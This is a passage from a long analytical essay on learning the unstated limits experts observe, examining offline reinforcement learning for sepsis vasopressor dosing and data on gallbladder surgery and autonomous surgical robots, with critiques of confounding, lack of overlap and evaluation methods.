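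The reasoning is the same as for the courier who passed up a faster route, but the way the method finds the better treatment has a weakness. Suppose an observer has a model of the courier's trips, none of which took less than 15 minutes, and uses it to generate a two-minute trip. The model might produce a route through the yard or through the wall of a house, because its data include no trip that short. A model of sepsis used to generate an impossible recovery may likewise produce a patient who responds to drugs as no real patient would.

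Zhang and colleagues could check their generated alternatives because they knew the true constraints of their simulated robots, but nobody knows the true constraints for treating sepsis. The method also assumes that the doctors' treatment was optimal. *Smart Imitator* describes this assumption as common in earlier work on imitating clinicians, which at first copied everything clinicians did and later copied only what preceded a good outcome. Neither approach is safe, since patients sometimes recover despite their treatment.

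### A ceiling far below the doctors' own

The policy that Fang and colleagues trained with the learned cost never gave more than 0.11 µg/kg/min, so its dose couldn't change suddenly by more than 0.75.

The learned ceiling succeeds in stopping a program from giving wild doses, but it is a much less convincing account of what doctors avoid. Doctors went above 0.75 in about one in 44 cases, presumably for patients whose blood pressure would not respond to less. The ceiling is about a seventh of that dose, so a policy that stays under it withholds doses that doctors sometimes give from the patients most likely to need them.

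Whether the 2.27% rate shows restraint depends on how often a high dose would have served the task. If only 3% of cases were serious enough to call for more than 0.75, doctors gave it in about three-quarters of them, which is hardly avoidance. If a doctor who thought only about blood pressure would have gone that high in 30% of cases, real doctors held back in more than nine out of ten of those. Most patients never need a high dose, so its absence from their records reflects low reward or lack of opportunity.

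The learned cost function also may not have produced the dose ceiling. A program that learns only from records may recommend small doses because they are so common in the records.

Fang and colleagues' other results are mixed. Their main score is higher when patients whose doctors gave doses close to the policy's were more likely to survive. The full method scored 60.00, compared with 58.90 without the learned cost constraint and 51.15 for DDPG, an earlier method that learns doses without any such constraint. So 7.75 points of the 8.85-point improvement over DDPG remained without the constraint.

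The policy's vasopressor doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.13, while a policy that never gave the drug had an error of only 0.32. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the policy's dose ceiling of 0.11. Its doses can differ from zero by at most 0.11, so its error should be no more than 0.32 + 0.11, or 0.43. Perhaps the researchers measured the error on a different scale, or for a different version of the policy.

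It also scored poorly, at −3.08, on the doubly robust estimate, which uses the records to predict how patients would do under a new policy. The estimate combines a model of outcomes with reweighted data from patients whose real treatment resembled the policy's.

### Sick patients or bad decisions

Fang and colleagues found that the learned cost rises with the severity of a patient's illness and with mortality. This would be expected if the cost identifies dangerous treatment, but also if it only identifies very sick patients, regardless of how their doctors treat them.

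This problem occurs throughout medicine, and researchers call it confounding by indication. The indication is the reason for giving a treatment, which here is the danger the patient is in. Patients in more danger get higher doses and are also more likely to die, so high doses and deaths occur together even if the drug helps. The invented figures below show how strong this confounding can be.

| Patients | Low dose | Died | High dose | Died |
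|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 moderately ill | 850 | 85 (10%) | 50 | 4 (8%) |
| 100 severely ill | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 870 | 97 (11%) | 130 | 44 (34%) |

The high dose lowers mortality in both groups. But in the whole population, patients who get it die three times as often as those who don't, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. An observer who didn't know how ill each patient was would conclude that doctors are right to use high doses sparingly and should use them even less.

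The Constraint Transformer does have information about severity, which should help it separate the two effects. But the cost only has to distinguish generated records from real ones. If the generated patients have more extreme measurements than the real ones, the cost can use those measurements and ignore the dose. One test would be to change only the latest dose in a real patient's record and see how much the cost changes. If it hardly changes, the cost is measuring how ill the patient is, which is not something doctors can choose or avoid.

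Adjusting for recorded severity may not be enough, either. In the 2025 OVISS study, which *ABC'S of AI* uses as an example, researchers trained a program to decide when patients in septic shock should start vasopressin, another vasopressor. The study covered more than 14,000 patients, and the researchers projected that the program's timing would have reduced the odds of death by 19%.

One way to judge such a result is the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain it away. For a ratio of risks $RR$ above 1,

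$$E = RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} .$$

If death is common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9. The inverse, 1.11, gives an E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor could therefore account for the whole benefit if it were associated with both the timing of vasopressin and the risk of death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. In the invented example, severely ill patients are 14 times as likely to get the high dose and five times as likely to die. Most of this confounding would show up in a real patient's measurements, but a small unmeasured fraction of it would be enough to overturn the vasopressin result.

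### Treatments that nobody tried

Confounding is a problem when doctors sometimes give a treatment and sometimes don't. If they never give it to a certain kind of patient, the records contain no outcomes to compare. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap.

The more consistently doctors avoid something, the less their records can show about whether it is harmful. If they always avoid it, the records contain no outcomes, and if they make exceptions, the only outcomes come from patients who were probably unusual. For the same reason, a whole profession can go on avoiding something harmless without noticing.

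Learning programs can go badly wrong where there is no overlap, meaning that similar patients all received similar treatment. Gottesman and colleagues used the records of 19,275 patients with sepsis and found that their learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest. Nearly all of those patients had been treated aggressively, and many had died. The program had no examples of similar patients who went untreated, so it estimated that something doctors rarely or never did might work better than treatments with known bad results. A ceiling of 0.11 might have the same cause.

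The lack of overlap also makes it difficult to judge a new policy from old records. A common approach gives each patient a weight,

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where the top line is the probability that the new policy would have chosen treatment $a_t$ for a patient in condition $s_t$, and the bottom line is the probability that a doctor would. Patients whose real treatment matches the new policy count for more. If the new policy always recommends exactly one treatment, a single mismatch makes the whole weight zero. Suppose it agrees with the doctors in 70% of steps, independently from one step to the next. Over the average stay of 13 steps, only about 1% of patients would match throughout.

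Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, but on average only 25 counted towards the estimate for the learned policy. Those 25 were also unusual, with stays of 3.7 steps. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 patients counted. With one version of this method, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors, because the patients who matched it had not needed them. The doubly robust estimate varies less, but it is affected by the errors in its model of outcomes. Fang and colleagues' result of −3.08 is therefore weak evidence against their policy.

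Their score of 60.00 is weak evidence for it. Gottesman and colleagues examined the same general idea, that a policy must be good if patients did best when their doctors agreed with it. They plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses, and mortality was lowest where the difference was zero. They then made the same plot for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that gave no treatment, and for vasopressors all three plots looked the same.

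This is partly because the sickest patients get the highest doses and are the most likely to die. Any policy that recommends small doses will therefore best match the doses given to patients who were going to live. A policy that never exceeds 0.11 would benefit from this even if it had learned nothing about safe treatment.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend that researchers evaluate only treatments that doctors have used often enough, and policies that don't depart far from current practice. This is sound advice for treating patients. Yan, Shen and colleagues argue in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that a program should also avoid patient conditions that the records don't cover, because even an ordinary-looking treatment can lead to one. But a program that stays within what the records cover for safety treats everything untried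 as forbidden, so it can't help anyone find out which untried treatments doctors were avoiding.

### Learning from the patients who died

Fatemi and colleagues used deaths and recoveries to find treatments that doctors gave and perhaps should have avoided, rather than assuming that doctors were right and asking what they avoided.

A medical dead-end is a condition from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do next. A patient in one is like the driver who is 74 m from an obstacle at 30 m/s. In the terms used for vehicles, death is the failure set, and the dead-ends make up the rest of the backward reachable tube.

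The method trains two neural networks. The first estimates the lowest probability of death that is still achievable after a given treatment, and the second estimates the highest probability of recovery. To train the first, the researchers set the reward at −1 for a death and 0 for everything else. The best achievable total after a treatment, called its value, is then $-q$, where $q$ is the lowest achievable probability of death. It has three parts:

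$$q=p_{\text{dead-end}}+p_{\text{now}}+p_{\text{later}} .$$

Here $p_{\text{dead-end}}$ is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, $p_{\text{now}}$ is the probability that the patient dies immediately, and $p_{\text{later}}$ is the probability that the patient dies later despite the best possible care. A treatment that makes death certain has a value of −1.

The researchers derive a safety rule from this: a policy should choose a treatment with a probability no greater than $1-q$, the best remaining chance of survival. If a treatment leaves at least an 80% risk of death, doctors should choose it at most 20% of the time. The rule doesn't require anyone to know the best treatment, which is an advantage when the records contain too little data to identify it.

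The researchers tested the networks on 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. They raised a red flag when the estimated risk of death was above 25% and the estimated chance of recovery was below 75%. Twenty-four hours before death, these thresholds flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%.

The false positives matter more than a rate of 0.6% suggests, because far more patients survived than died. If every test patient had a record going back that far, the flags would cover about 34 of the 282 patients who died (12%) and about 16 of the 2,660 who survived (0.6%). Roughly one flag in three would then belong to a patient who survived.

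The flags alone can't establish Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion that the flagged treatments reduced patients' chances of survival. In theory a dead-end has a value of −1, but a treatment is red-flagged once its value falls to −0.25. If a patient had a 30% risk of dying under every treatment, all of the treatments could be flagged, including the best one. To show that a treatment reduced a patient's chances, the researchers have to compare it with other treatments for the same patient.

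Fatemi and colleagues did make such a comparison, for 74 patients who died and 77 who survived. By the networks' estimates, the treatments doctors chose were clearly worse than the safest five of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The estimates also began to fall 4 to 8 hours before a flag. Until then, the two groups had similar estimates and organ failure scores, and the researchers take this as evidence that the groups did not differ at the start.

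That helps, but it covers only what the records contain. The networks' estimates for the "safer" treatments may also be based on patients who received them because they were less ill, or on very few patients. The method is still subject to confounding by indication and a lack of overlap, although it needs less from the data than a search for the best treatment would.

Another complication is that the researchers marked a death at the last entry in the patient's record, which may be when the patient asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected life support. The clinical notes they cite as confirmation of a dead-end mention a discussion about giving comfort care only. This shows that the doctors thought the patient could not recover, but it isn't independent evidence that they were right.

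Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method in another hospital or ask clinicians to review the treatments it flagged. They also warn against using it to refuse anyone treatment. A follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used a newer database of 6,188 patients and hourly instead of four-hour steps. The shorter steps should capture more of what doctors did.

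The Constraint Transformer looks for tacit harms in what doctors leave out, but there is no evidence that leaving those treatments out helped patients. The dead-end method uses evidence about outcomes, but only for treatments doctors were willing to give, so it can't reveal harms they always avoided.

### Doctors who differ

Doctors treat sepsis in different ways; some may prefer fluids, for example, while others turn to vasopressors early. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for limits that different types of expert share, tests whether allowing for such differences helps. The researchers mixed paths from the simulated experts who liked grass with paths from those who liked rocks, then ran the method once assuming two types of expert and once assuming only one. Over 50 repetitions, the version with two types found 95.5% of the forbidden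 squares on average, and the version with one type found 93.5%. Of the squares marked as forbidden, 86.9% were correct with two types and 85.7% with one. Both differences are small compared with the variation between repetitions.

On a small grid, their method's average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. But the version with only one type of expert also had an error of 0.027 in the test with 50 repetitions. So most of the improvement over earlier methods seems to come from something other than distinguishing between experts, perhaps from learning their preferences in the first place.

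None of these tests used clinical data, and hospital records would raise two problems that the grid did not. Researchers have to specify in advance how many types of expert there are, and the method can forbid only situations that no expert ever entered. If one doctor in a set of sepsis records had given 0.8 µg/kg/min even once, the method could not forbid that dose.

### Signs that nobody recorded

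Some apparent differences between doctors may come from gaps in the records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for the rest. Every doctor chooses correctly, but if the database leaves out blood pressure, an observer will conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time.

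Signs missing from the record could also make doctors appear to avoid a dose when they don't, or hide a real avoidance. The neonatal nurses noticed a change in skin colour or unusual sluggishness, and a database of vital signs and laboratory results may contain neither. If doctors withhold a high dose from patients who look a certain way, the record will show them giving it to some patients and not to others who seem identical. An observer would think the doctors were inconsistent when they were following a strict rule. This error is especially likely with tacit knowledge, because people don't think to record signs they can't name.

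Benac and colleagues can't recover the missing information, but they estimate how much of it there would have to be. They give each patient $n$ an adjustment $z_n$ that stands for whatever the doctors knew and the database lacks, and then look for the smallest adjustments that make the doctors' decisions look sensible:

$$\min_{\{z_n\},\,\theta}\ \sum_n \lVert z_n\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{n,t}\big\lVert a_{nt}-\pi^*_{r_\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\big\rVert\le \zeta .$$

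In this formula, $x_{nt}$ is what the database contains about the patient at step $t$, $a_{nt}$ is the treatment the doctor chose, and $\pi^*_{r_\theta}$ is the best policy for a reward $r_\theta$ that all patients share. The number $\zeta$ sets how closely the policy must match the doctors. In practice, the researchers first explain as much as they can from the recorded data, then add adjustments for the rest.

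In the experiments, which included simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and real intensive care data, the adjustments grew with the amount of missing information but stayed small when that information had no bearing on the decisions. Researchers could use large adjustments to choose which decisions to ask doctors about. The method assumes that the doctors were careful, so a large adjustment could also be a sign that they were not.

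### Limits that doctors break

Some limits on sepsis treatment are already written down, so researchers can compare them with the learned ones. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) turned parts of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines into rules for a computer. Examples of violations are giving a high dose of a vasopressor before the patient has had adequate fluids and continuing aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilized.

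| Who decides the treatment | Decisions that break the rules | Estimated value of the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Learned policy, measurements only | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Learned policy, richer description of the patient | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Same, measurements only, with a limit on violations | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Same, richer description, with a limit on violations | 5.3% | 0.662 |

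The estimated values come from the same kind of records that Gottesman and colleagues used, so they call for the same caution. The violation rates are more informative. A better description of the patient reduced violations even when training did not penalize them, probably because many violations result from missing information about what the patient has already received.

The written rules also depend on timing, which a fixed number like 0.75 leaves out. Under these rules, a high dose is objectionable if it comes too early, but the same dose may be proper treatment a few hours later. If doctors' tacit limits have a similar form, a method that looks for a maximum dose will miss them. In this respect, the Constraint Transformer's use of history is a clear advance on methods that consider only the present step.

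Doctors broke the written rules in 7.9% of decisions, but this figure does not distinguish errors from justified exceptions. The best policy in the table broke the rules less often. It may be safer than the doctors, or it may be following a rule in cases where an experienced doctor would see a reason not to.

The policies in the last two rows had to keep their average rate of violations near or below 10%. A policy could meet that target by making a minor mistake in one step out of ten for every patient, or by treating one patient in ten wrongly throughout. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that limits on averages may be inadequate for clinical use when a rare violation is severe, and that it may be necessary to block particular actions and leave the final authority with clinicians.

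Doctors' notes are another source of evidence about why they gave or withheld a drug. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns the goals of treatment from such notes instead of inferring them from the doses alone. Notes could help explain the 2.27% of cases in which doctors went above 0.75, since doctors tend to justify unusual decisions in writing. They will help less with doses that doctors never considered.

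## Gallbladder surgery: where surgeons do not cut

Surgeons who remove gallbladders have a written rule about what they must see before they cut, and they have learned to look for it in nearly every patient. The operation therefore shows how much surgeons can explain about what they avoid, and how much the written rule still leaves out.

The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, joins it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The standard way to remove the gallbladder is keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works with a camera and long instruments through small incisions. *A Digital Twin Approach for Contextual Assistance for Surgeons* describes how the surgeon removes the tissue around the cystic duct and the cystic artery, closes both with clips, and cuts them to free the gallbladder.

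The biggest danger is cutting the main bile duct instead of the cystic duct. The two can look alike, especially when inflammation has stuck everything together. *Improving Surgical Scene Semantic Segmentation through a Deep Learning Architecture* counts injury to the bile duct among the most serious complications of the operation. Any surgeon could name this harm, so it is not tacit.

Cutting the main bile duct by mistake also differs from a highway crash. A driver moving at 30 m/s, 74 m from an obstacle, knows a crash is coming but can't stop in time. A surgeon about to cut the duct could still stop, but sees no reason to because they have misread the anatomy. Better reactions would not help the surgeon, so the precaution has to come earlier, while they are still working out which tube is which.

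### What must be visible before the cut

The rule is called the critical view of safety, and surgeons have taught it since the 1990s. Before clipping or cutting either tube, the surgeon has to meet three conditions. First, the surgeon must clear fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, which lies between the gallbladder, the liver and the main duct. Second, the surgeon must separate the lowest part of the gallbladder from the liver, so that the liver is visible behind it. Third, the surgeon must see exactly two tubes entering the gallbladder.

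The main bile duct doesn't enter the gallbladder, so if the gallbladder hangs from only two tubes with nothing hidden behind them, those tubes should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The surgeon can be sure of this without looking for the main bile duct, and so avoids dissecting close to it.

The rule turns "don't cut the bile duct" into conditions that a second person can check on a screen. The plain instruction is useless to someone who has mistaken one duct for another. *Surgical data science* describes DeepCVS, a neural network that attempts the same check by outlining the anatomy in a video image and assessing whether the view meets the criteria.

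Even so, the rule leaves a lot to judgement. Surgeons have to decide when the view is clear enough. They also have to cut tissue to get the view, and the rule covers only what they do to the two tubes afterwards. The view is hardest to get in the patients who need it most. *Surgical data science* cites a study of more than 1,000 operations at two institutions in which disease severity was associated with surgeons' ability to verify the view. A surgeon who can't get it has to decide whether to keep dissecting, open the abdomen, remove only part of the gallbladder, or stop, and the three conditions don't help with that choice.

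Surgeons have some written guidance for the earlier dissection. According to *Computer vision in surgery*, guidelines suggest using anatomical landmarks to find a safe place for the first incision. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* applies this guidance by using a line through three landmarks: a groove in the liver, the base of one of its segments, and the point where the gallbladder narrows into the cystic duct. The ligament that contains the main bile duct lies below the line. Two surgeons drew the zone on images from 73 videos, an expert checked their drawings, and a network learned to reproduce them.

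Before dissection, though, fat hides the third landmark. The surgeons who drew the line had to imagine where it was, using images taken later in the same operation, when the dissection was complete. This may well make their line more accurate, but it also adds knowledge that nobody had when the first cut was made. The line records where the danger turned out to be, which is not quite the same as what the operating surgeon avoided.

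### Asking experts to mark the danger

Madani and colleagues relied less on verbal descriptions and more on having surgeons mark images. According to *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review, they selected ten frames from each of 290 videos of the operation, all from before the surgeon clipped and cut the tubes. Three expert surgeons marked where it would be safe to dissect and where it would be dangerous. A fourth, a specialist in liver and bile duct surgery, then reviewed the markings.

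The safe zone, "Go", was in the hepatocystic triangle near the lower edge of the gallbladder. The dangerous zone, "No-Go", included the deepest part of the triangle, the ligament containing the main bile duct, and the area where vessels and ducts enter the liver. The researchers trained a network, GoNoGoNet, to classify each pixel so that it could overlay coloured zones on video of an operation. Reviews differ on where the videos came from. One lists American and European hospitals, while *Surgical data science* lists 37 countries. Videos from 37 countries would be much better for this purpose, since the surgeons are less likely to share one teacher's habits.

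*Surgical data science* concludes only that such a network "may be able to" identify the zones. This caution seems right because the usual scores are easy to misread. If the dangerous zone covers 10% of a frame, a network that marks nothing as dangerous still classifies 90% of the pixels correctly. A stricter measure divides the area two markings share by the total area they cover. If two surgeons each mark 100 pixels and 60 of those overlap, they cover 140 pixels in total and the score is 60/140, or 0.43, even though each surgeon marked most of what the other did.

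The same measure could show how much the experts differ from one another, which matters more than the network's score. If the experts' annotations overlap by only 0.43, a network that overlaps with one expert's annotations by 0.43 is doing about as well as another expert. Having one surgeon review the others' work produces a single answer to train on, but it removes the disagreement from the data.

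There is good evidence that experts disagree about this operation. In a project at the surgeon Carol-anne Moulton's laboratory, St-Martin showed edited videos of gallbladder removals to ten surgeons who had each done more than 250, and asked them to think aloud as if they were in the room. St-Martin then identified the moments when each surgeon became concerned. The surgeons largely agreed on some of these moments, but the main finding was how much they varied. St-Martin suggests there may be no gold standard of judgement to measure people against.

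The zones are an advance on the omission studies, in which surgeons describing their work from memory left out most of the decisions. A surgeon who can't define the edge of the dangerous zone in words may still be able to draw it. But marking a frame is still a form of telling, because somebody stops the video, asks the expert a question, and allows as long as necessary for an answer. The result shows that surgeons can recognise danger when asked, but not that anyone could work out the same zone from a record of where surgeons cut.

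Researchers could check this by comparing the experts' markings with what the operating surgeons went on to do in the same videos. If the surgeons kept their instruments out of the No-Go zone even when a route through it would have been quicker, the markings describe an area that surgeons do avoid. If they often entered it without causing injury, the experts may have marked a larger area than surgeons avoid in practice, perhaps because marking extra tissue on a picture doesn't slow down an operation.

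### When surgeons slow down

Surgeons may also behave differently near the places they avoid, so a record of their movements might contain more than the places they stayed away from. Moulton and Regehr (2010), in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, interviewed 28 surgeons in several specialties for an hour each. They also spent 147 hours watching five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons over 29 operations.

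They found that surgeons work largely automatically and switch to a more effortful state when necessary. The switch took four forms, ranging from stopping the operation altogether to "fine-tuning", in which the surgeon carried on while attending to a minor event. Surgeons sometimes failed to switch when they needed to, which they call "drifting", and this led to errors and near misses.

As HealthLeaders Media points out, "slowing down" is a slightly misleading name because it refers to attention, not speed. A motion sensor would detect the change in attention only if the surgeon's movements also slowed, and in the mildest form they may not. St-Martin notes that a surgeon can detect a critical structure and deliberately avoid it without any observable behaviour.

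Still, some signs would be visible in a recording, and each has innocent explanations.

| Sign in the recording | Why it might mark an avoidance | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A pause | The surgeon is checking the anatomy | Teaching, a smeared camera, waiting for an instrument |
| An unplanned change of instrument | A gentler tool is safer near the duct | Preference, or a tool that works badly |
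| A call for help | The surgeon doubts what to do next | Hospital rules, or a trainee operating |
| An approach followed by a withdrawal | The surgeon considered a cut and rejected it | Poor aim, or a better angle elsewhere |

Teaching is a serious alternative explanation for why surgeons slow down. *Maintaining operative efficiency while allowing sufficient time* analysed video and interviews for more than 400 moments when a trainee was operating. The senior surgeons told trainees to slow down for a crucial step, but also when giving them more independence. They told trainees to speed up when a slow operation could itself endanger the patient, so speeding up can also be a response to danger.

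A pause on its own would be weak evidence of danger, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, and the surgeon is worried about a hidden structure in 50 of them. If the surgeon pauses in 60% of the worrying moments and 10% of the others, there will be 30 pauses in worrying moments and 95 in the rest. Only about one pause in four would then happen when the surgeon was worried.

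An approach followed by a withdrawal would look more promising to me than the other signs if researchers could detect it reliably. Records of avoidance usually don't show whether the expert had an opportunity to act. Here the surgeon was in a position to make the cut, seemed about to, and didn't, which is close to a record of that opportunity. If surgeons withdrew in 20% of the moments that worried them and 1% of the others, about half of all withdrawals would reflect a worry.

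Observing when surgeons slow down could also help show whether they avoid a spot out of habit. A surgeon who avoids it only because a teacher did has no reason to become more attentive near it. If surgeons become more attentive only in patients whose duct lies unusually close, habit is a poor explanation. But this works only for dangers that surgeons notice, which an interviewer could have asked about. Surgeons also won't slow down for the bad options that, as Minsky argued, never come to mind.

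Smooth movement isn't evidence of safety either. One surgeon in Moulton and Regehr's study said that bile duct injuries always happen in easy gallbladders, and explained that the team had been chatting and was less diligent than it should have been. Until the injury, a recording of that operation might have looked like an expert's.

The obvious remedy is to combine recordings with interviews. Groenier, Christoph and colleagues (2020), in *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations*, did this with five radiologists over 41 consultations, interviewing them before and after each one and observing them during it. This let the researchers separate the difficulties the radiologists had planned for from those that came up on the spot. Researchers could do the same with surgeons and build the second interview around the surgeons' pauses and withdrawals.

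### Robots that copy safe movements

Engineers have begun to train robots on recordings of surgery without first working out what the demonstrator was avoiding. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot at Johns Hopkins University that completed part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders that were new to it, without human intervention or failures.

Eight successes out of eight is impressive for a procedure this long, but it is a small sample. A robot with a 69% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

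The robot did the clipping and cutting. In an interview for Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Axel Krieger, who worked on the robot, described dissection as a separate part of the operation. So the robot did not have to decide where it was safe to dissect, which the critical view does not settle. The organs also came from healthy pigs, and nothing could bleed because the animals were dead.

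The *SRT-H* project page reports about 18,000 training demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. Krieger described the system as watching expert surgeons, but *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* reports that a trained research assistant was at the controls. If that is correct, the robot learned from someone who knew the task well but may not have had a surgeon's sense of danger, and we can learn little from its success about whether such a sense can be copied.

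The robot's control system has two levels. The upper level processes the camera images and produces an instruction in ordinary language, which the lower level turns into movement. The instruction is either the next task or a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. A person can also give corrections by voice, but during the eight test operations the robot generated its own. In one video, the clip applier approaches both tubes at once, and the upper level redirects it to one.

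The robot could do this because the team had supplemented normal demonstrations by deliberately putting it into bad positions, with a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and demonstrating how to recover. Krieger called getting the right training data the hardest part of the work and said he had to ask himself how the robot might fail. The engineers therefore had to think of the mistakes themselves and add them to the data. This limits the demonstrations to mistakes that people can anticipate and a robot can undo, which excludes cutting through the main bile duct, since moving the scissors back would not reverse the cut.

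*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to living animals. The team attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix from four live rabbits, and trained a robot on them. The robot then completed the operation in three of four other rabbits, including the cut with an electrically heated instrument. In the fourth, a limit on the robot's joints stopped it before it began, and a surgeon completed the operation by hand. All four animals were well a week later.

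The surgeon supervised throughout and told the robot by keypress which phase the operation was in, because the robot's own estimate agreed with the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. Many of the precautions were also programmed. The robot could switch on the current only if five conditions held, including that the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed. The jaws were closed whenever the current was on, but this isn't evidence that the robot had learned the precaution from the surgeon, because the program required it.

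Before the live operations, Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator, with 16 trials each. Several differed only in how much of the robot's vision network the researchers had retrained on the demonstrations. A violation means the instrument strained more than 10 mm away from its entry point into the body, for example because it was pushing hard on tissue.

| Blocks of the vision network retrained | Error in predicting the surgeons' movements | Trials with a violation | Trials that reached and gripped the tissue without one |
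|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The more closely a version predicted what the surgeons did, the more often it did something they would not have done. This can happen because the prediction error is an average over all movements and counts a harmless difference of a millimetre the same as a dangerous one. The surgeons' recordings also contain few situations in which things have started to go wrong, so a robot that copies them very well may not have learned what to do once it drifts into one.

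### The tube on the left

Copying therefore works least well when the anatomy is unusual. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robots in a simulated world, gives written criteria for success in the same clipping and cutting tasks. To place the first clip, the robot has to move to "the left tube (cystic duct)", close the clip around it and withdraw. This description fits a normal gallbladder seen from the usual angle. A robot that had learned to clip whatever tube was on the left would meet the criterion in those cases, but it would clip the main bile duct in a patient whose main bile duct was on the left.

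The 18,000 demonstrations don't help much with this, because they come from only thirty-odd gallbladders, with up to 600 demonstrations for each. The relevant sample size is the number of animals, just as it was the number of couriers when five couriers made fifty trips. If 2% of animals had an anatomy in which left and right were misleading, the chance of finding none among 30 would be $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%.

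In ordinary patients, a robot that has only learned to clip on the left makes the same movements as a surgeon who is avoiding the bile duct. Their movements differ only when the duct is somewhere else, because the surgeon adjusts to avoid it and the robot doesn't. The Johns Hopkins robot may have learned what the surgeon looks for, since it coped with normal variation between pigs and with red dye that imitated blood. But nobody has reported testing it on a gallbladder chosen to make the usual movements dangerous.

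Some engineers specify the prohibition directly. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) write in *SSP* that methods like the Johns Hopkins one often don't specifically account for critical safety constraints. Their system adds a safety filter, like the one for the braking car, to any trained robot. The filter keeps the instrument out of no-go zones. It also keeps the instrument within a fixed distance of positions in the demonstrations, because the system's model of how the robot moves is unreliable elsewhere. The system had almost no violations in simulation and on a real surgical robot.

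The second limit is only a precaution and does not describe what surgeons avoid. The no-go zones are real prohibitions, but people set them and must already know where they belong. The robot in *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) also relies on what people already know. It separates the gallbladder from pig livers by following a boundary that it learned from labelled images.

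### What a test on surgical recordings would need

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies inverse constraint learning to recordings of surgery. The closest work is *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (2018), which predates most of the field. Lee, Laskey and colleagues wanted to stop a robot from making mistakes that are difficult to define in advance, such as pulling too hard on tissue. They estimated which situations the demonstrations covered, treated all others as possibly unsafe, and had the robot turn back when it neared the edge of the covered situations.

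On a da Vinci surgical robot that had to follow a line on a moving piece of gauze, the method cut collisions from 76% of attempts to 12% and raised completed attempts from 24% to 52%. The robot halted in the remaining 36%, which is acceptable for a robot given the drop in collisions. But because the method uses no reward, it can't distinguish forbidden actions from ones the demonstrators just never tried.

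To do better, researchers would need to know when surgeons had an opportunity to cut, which means establishing which tissue was within reach at each moment and whether cutting it would have advanced the operation. Motion data alone don't show this because they don't include the anatomy, so somebody would have to match them with the video.

Suitable recordings are starting to appear. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a data release from the Versius surgical robot that includes 99 gallbladder removals in people, with the movements of the surgeons' hand controllers. The *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2024) has motion recordings from seven surgeons operating on pig organs. Their experience ranged from 65 to 1,500 procedures, which would be useful for comparing experts with relative beginners. But they all followed one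 university's standard technique, so it is very hard to tell whether they avoided an action because it is harmful or out of habit. They also skipped the step of cutting the duct and artery.

Patients with unusual anatomy would provide the best test of whether surgeons avoid the main bile duct only out of habit. Suppose that in 2% of patients the duct lies where surgeons usually dissect, and that a surgeon working purely from habit would dissect there anyway half the time. If surgeons avoided that spot in all of ten such patients, it would be strong evidence against habit, because habit alone would produce that result only about one time in a thousand ($0.5^{10}$). But finding ten such patients would take around 500 operations. The 99 Versius operations would include about two, and surgeons working purely from habit would avoid the spot in both a quarter of the time.

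Gallbladder surgery does have a great advantage for such a study, because much of the answer is already known. As with the obstacle on Scobee and Sastry's floor, researchers could hide the experts' No-Go markings from the algorithm, let it infer a forbidden zone from the movements, and compare the two. If it recovered most of the marked zone, any unmarked area that surgeons also avoided would be worth showing to them. Any tacit harms would appear among these areas, along with many habits and errors.

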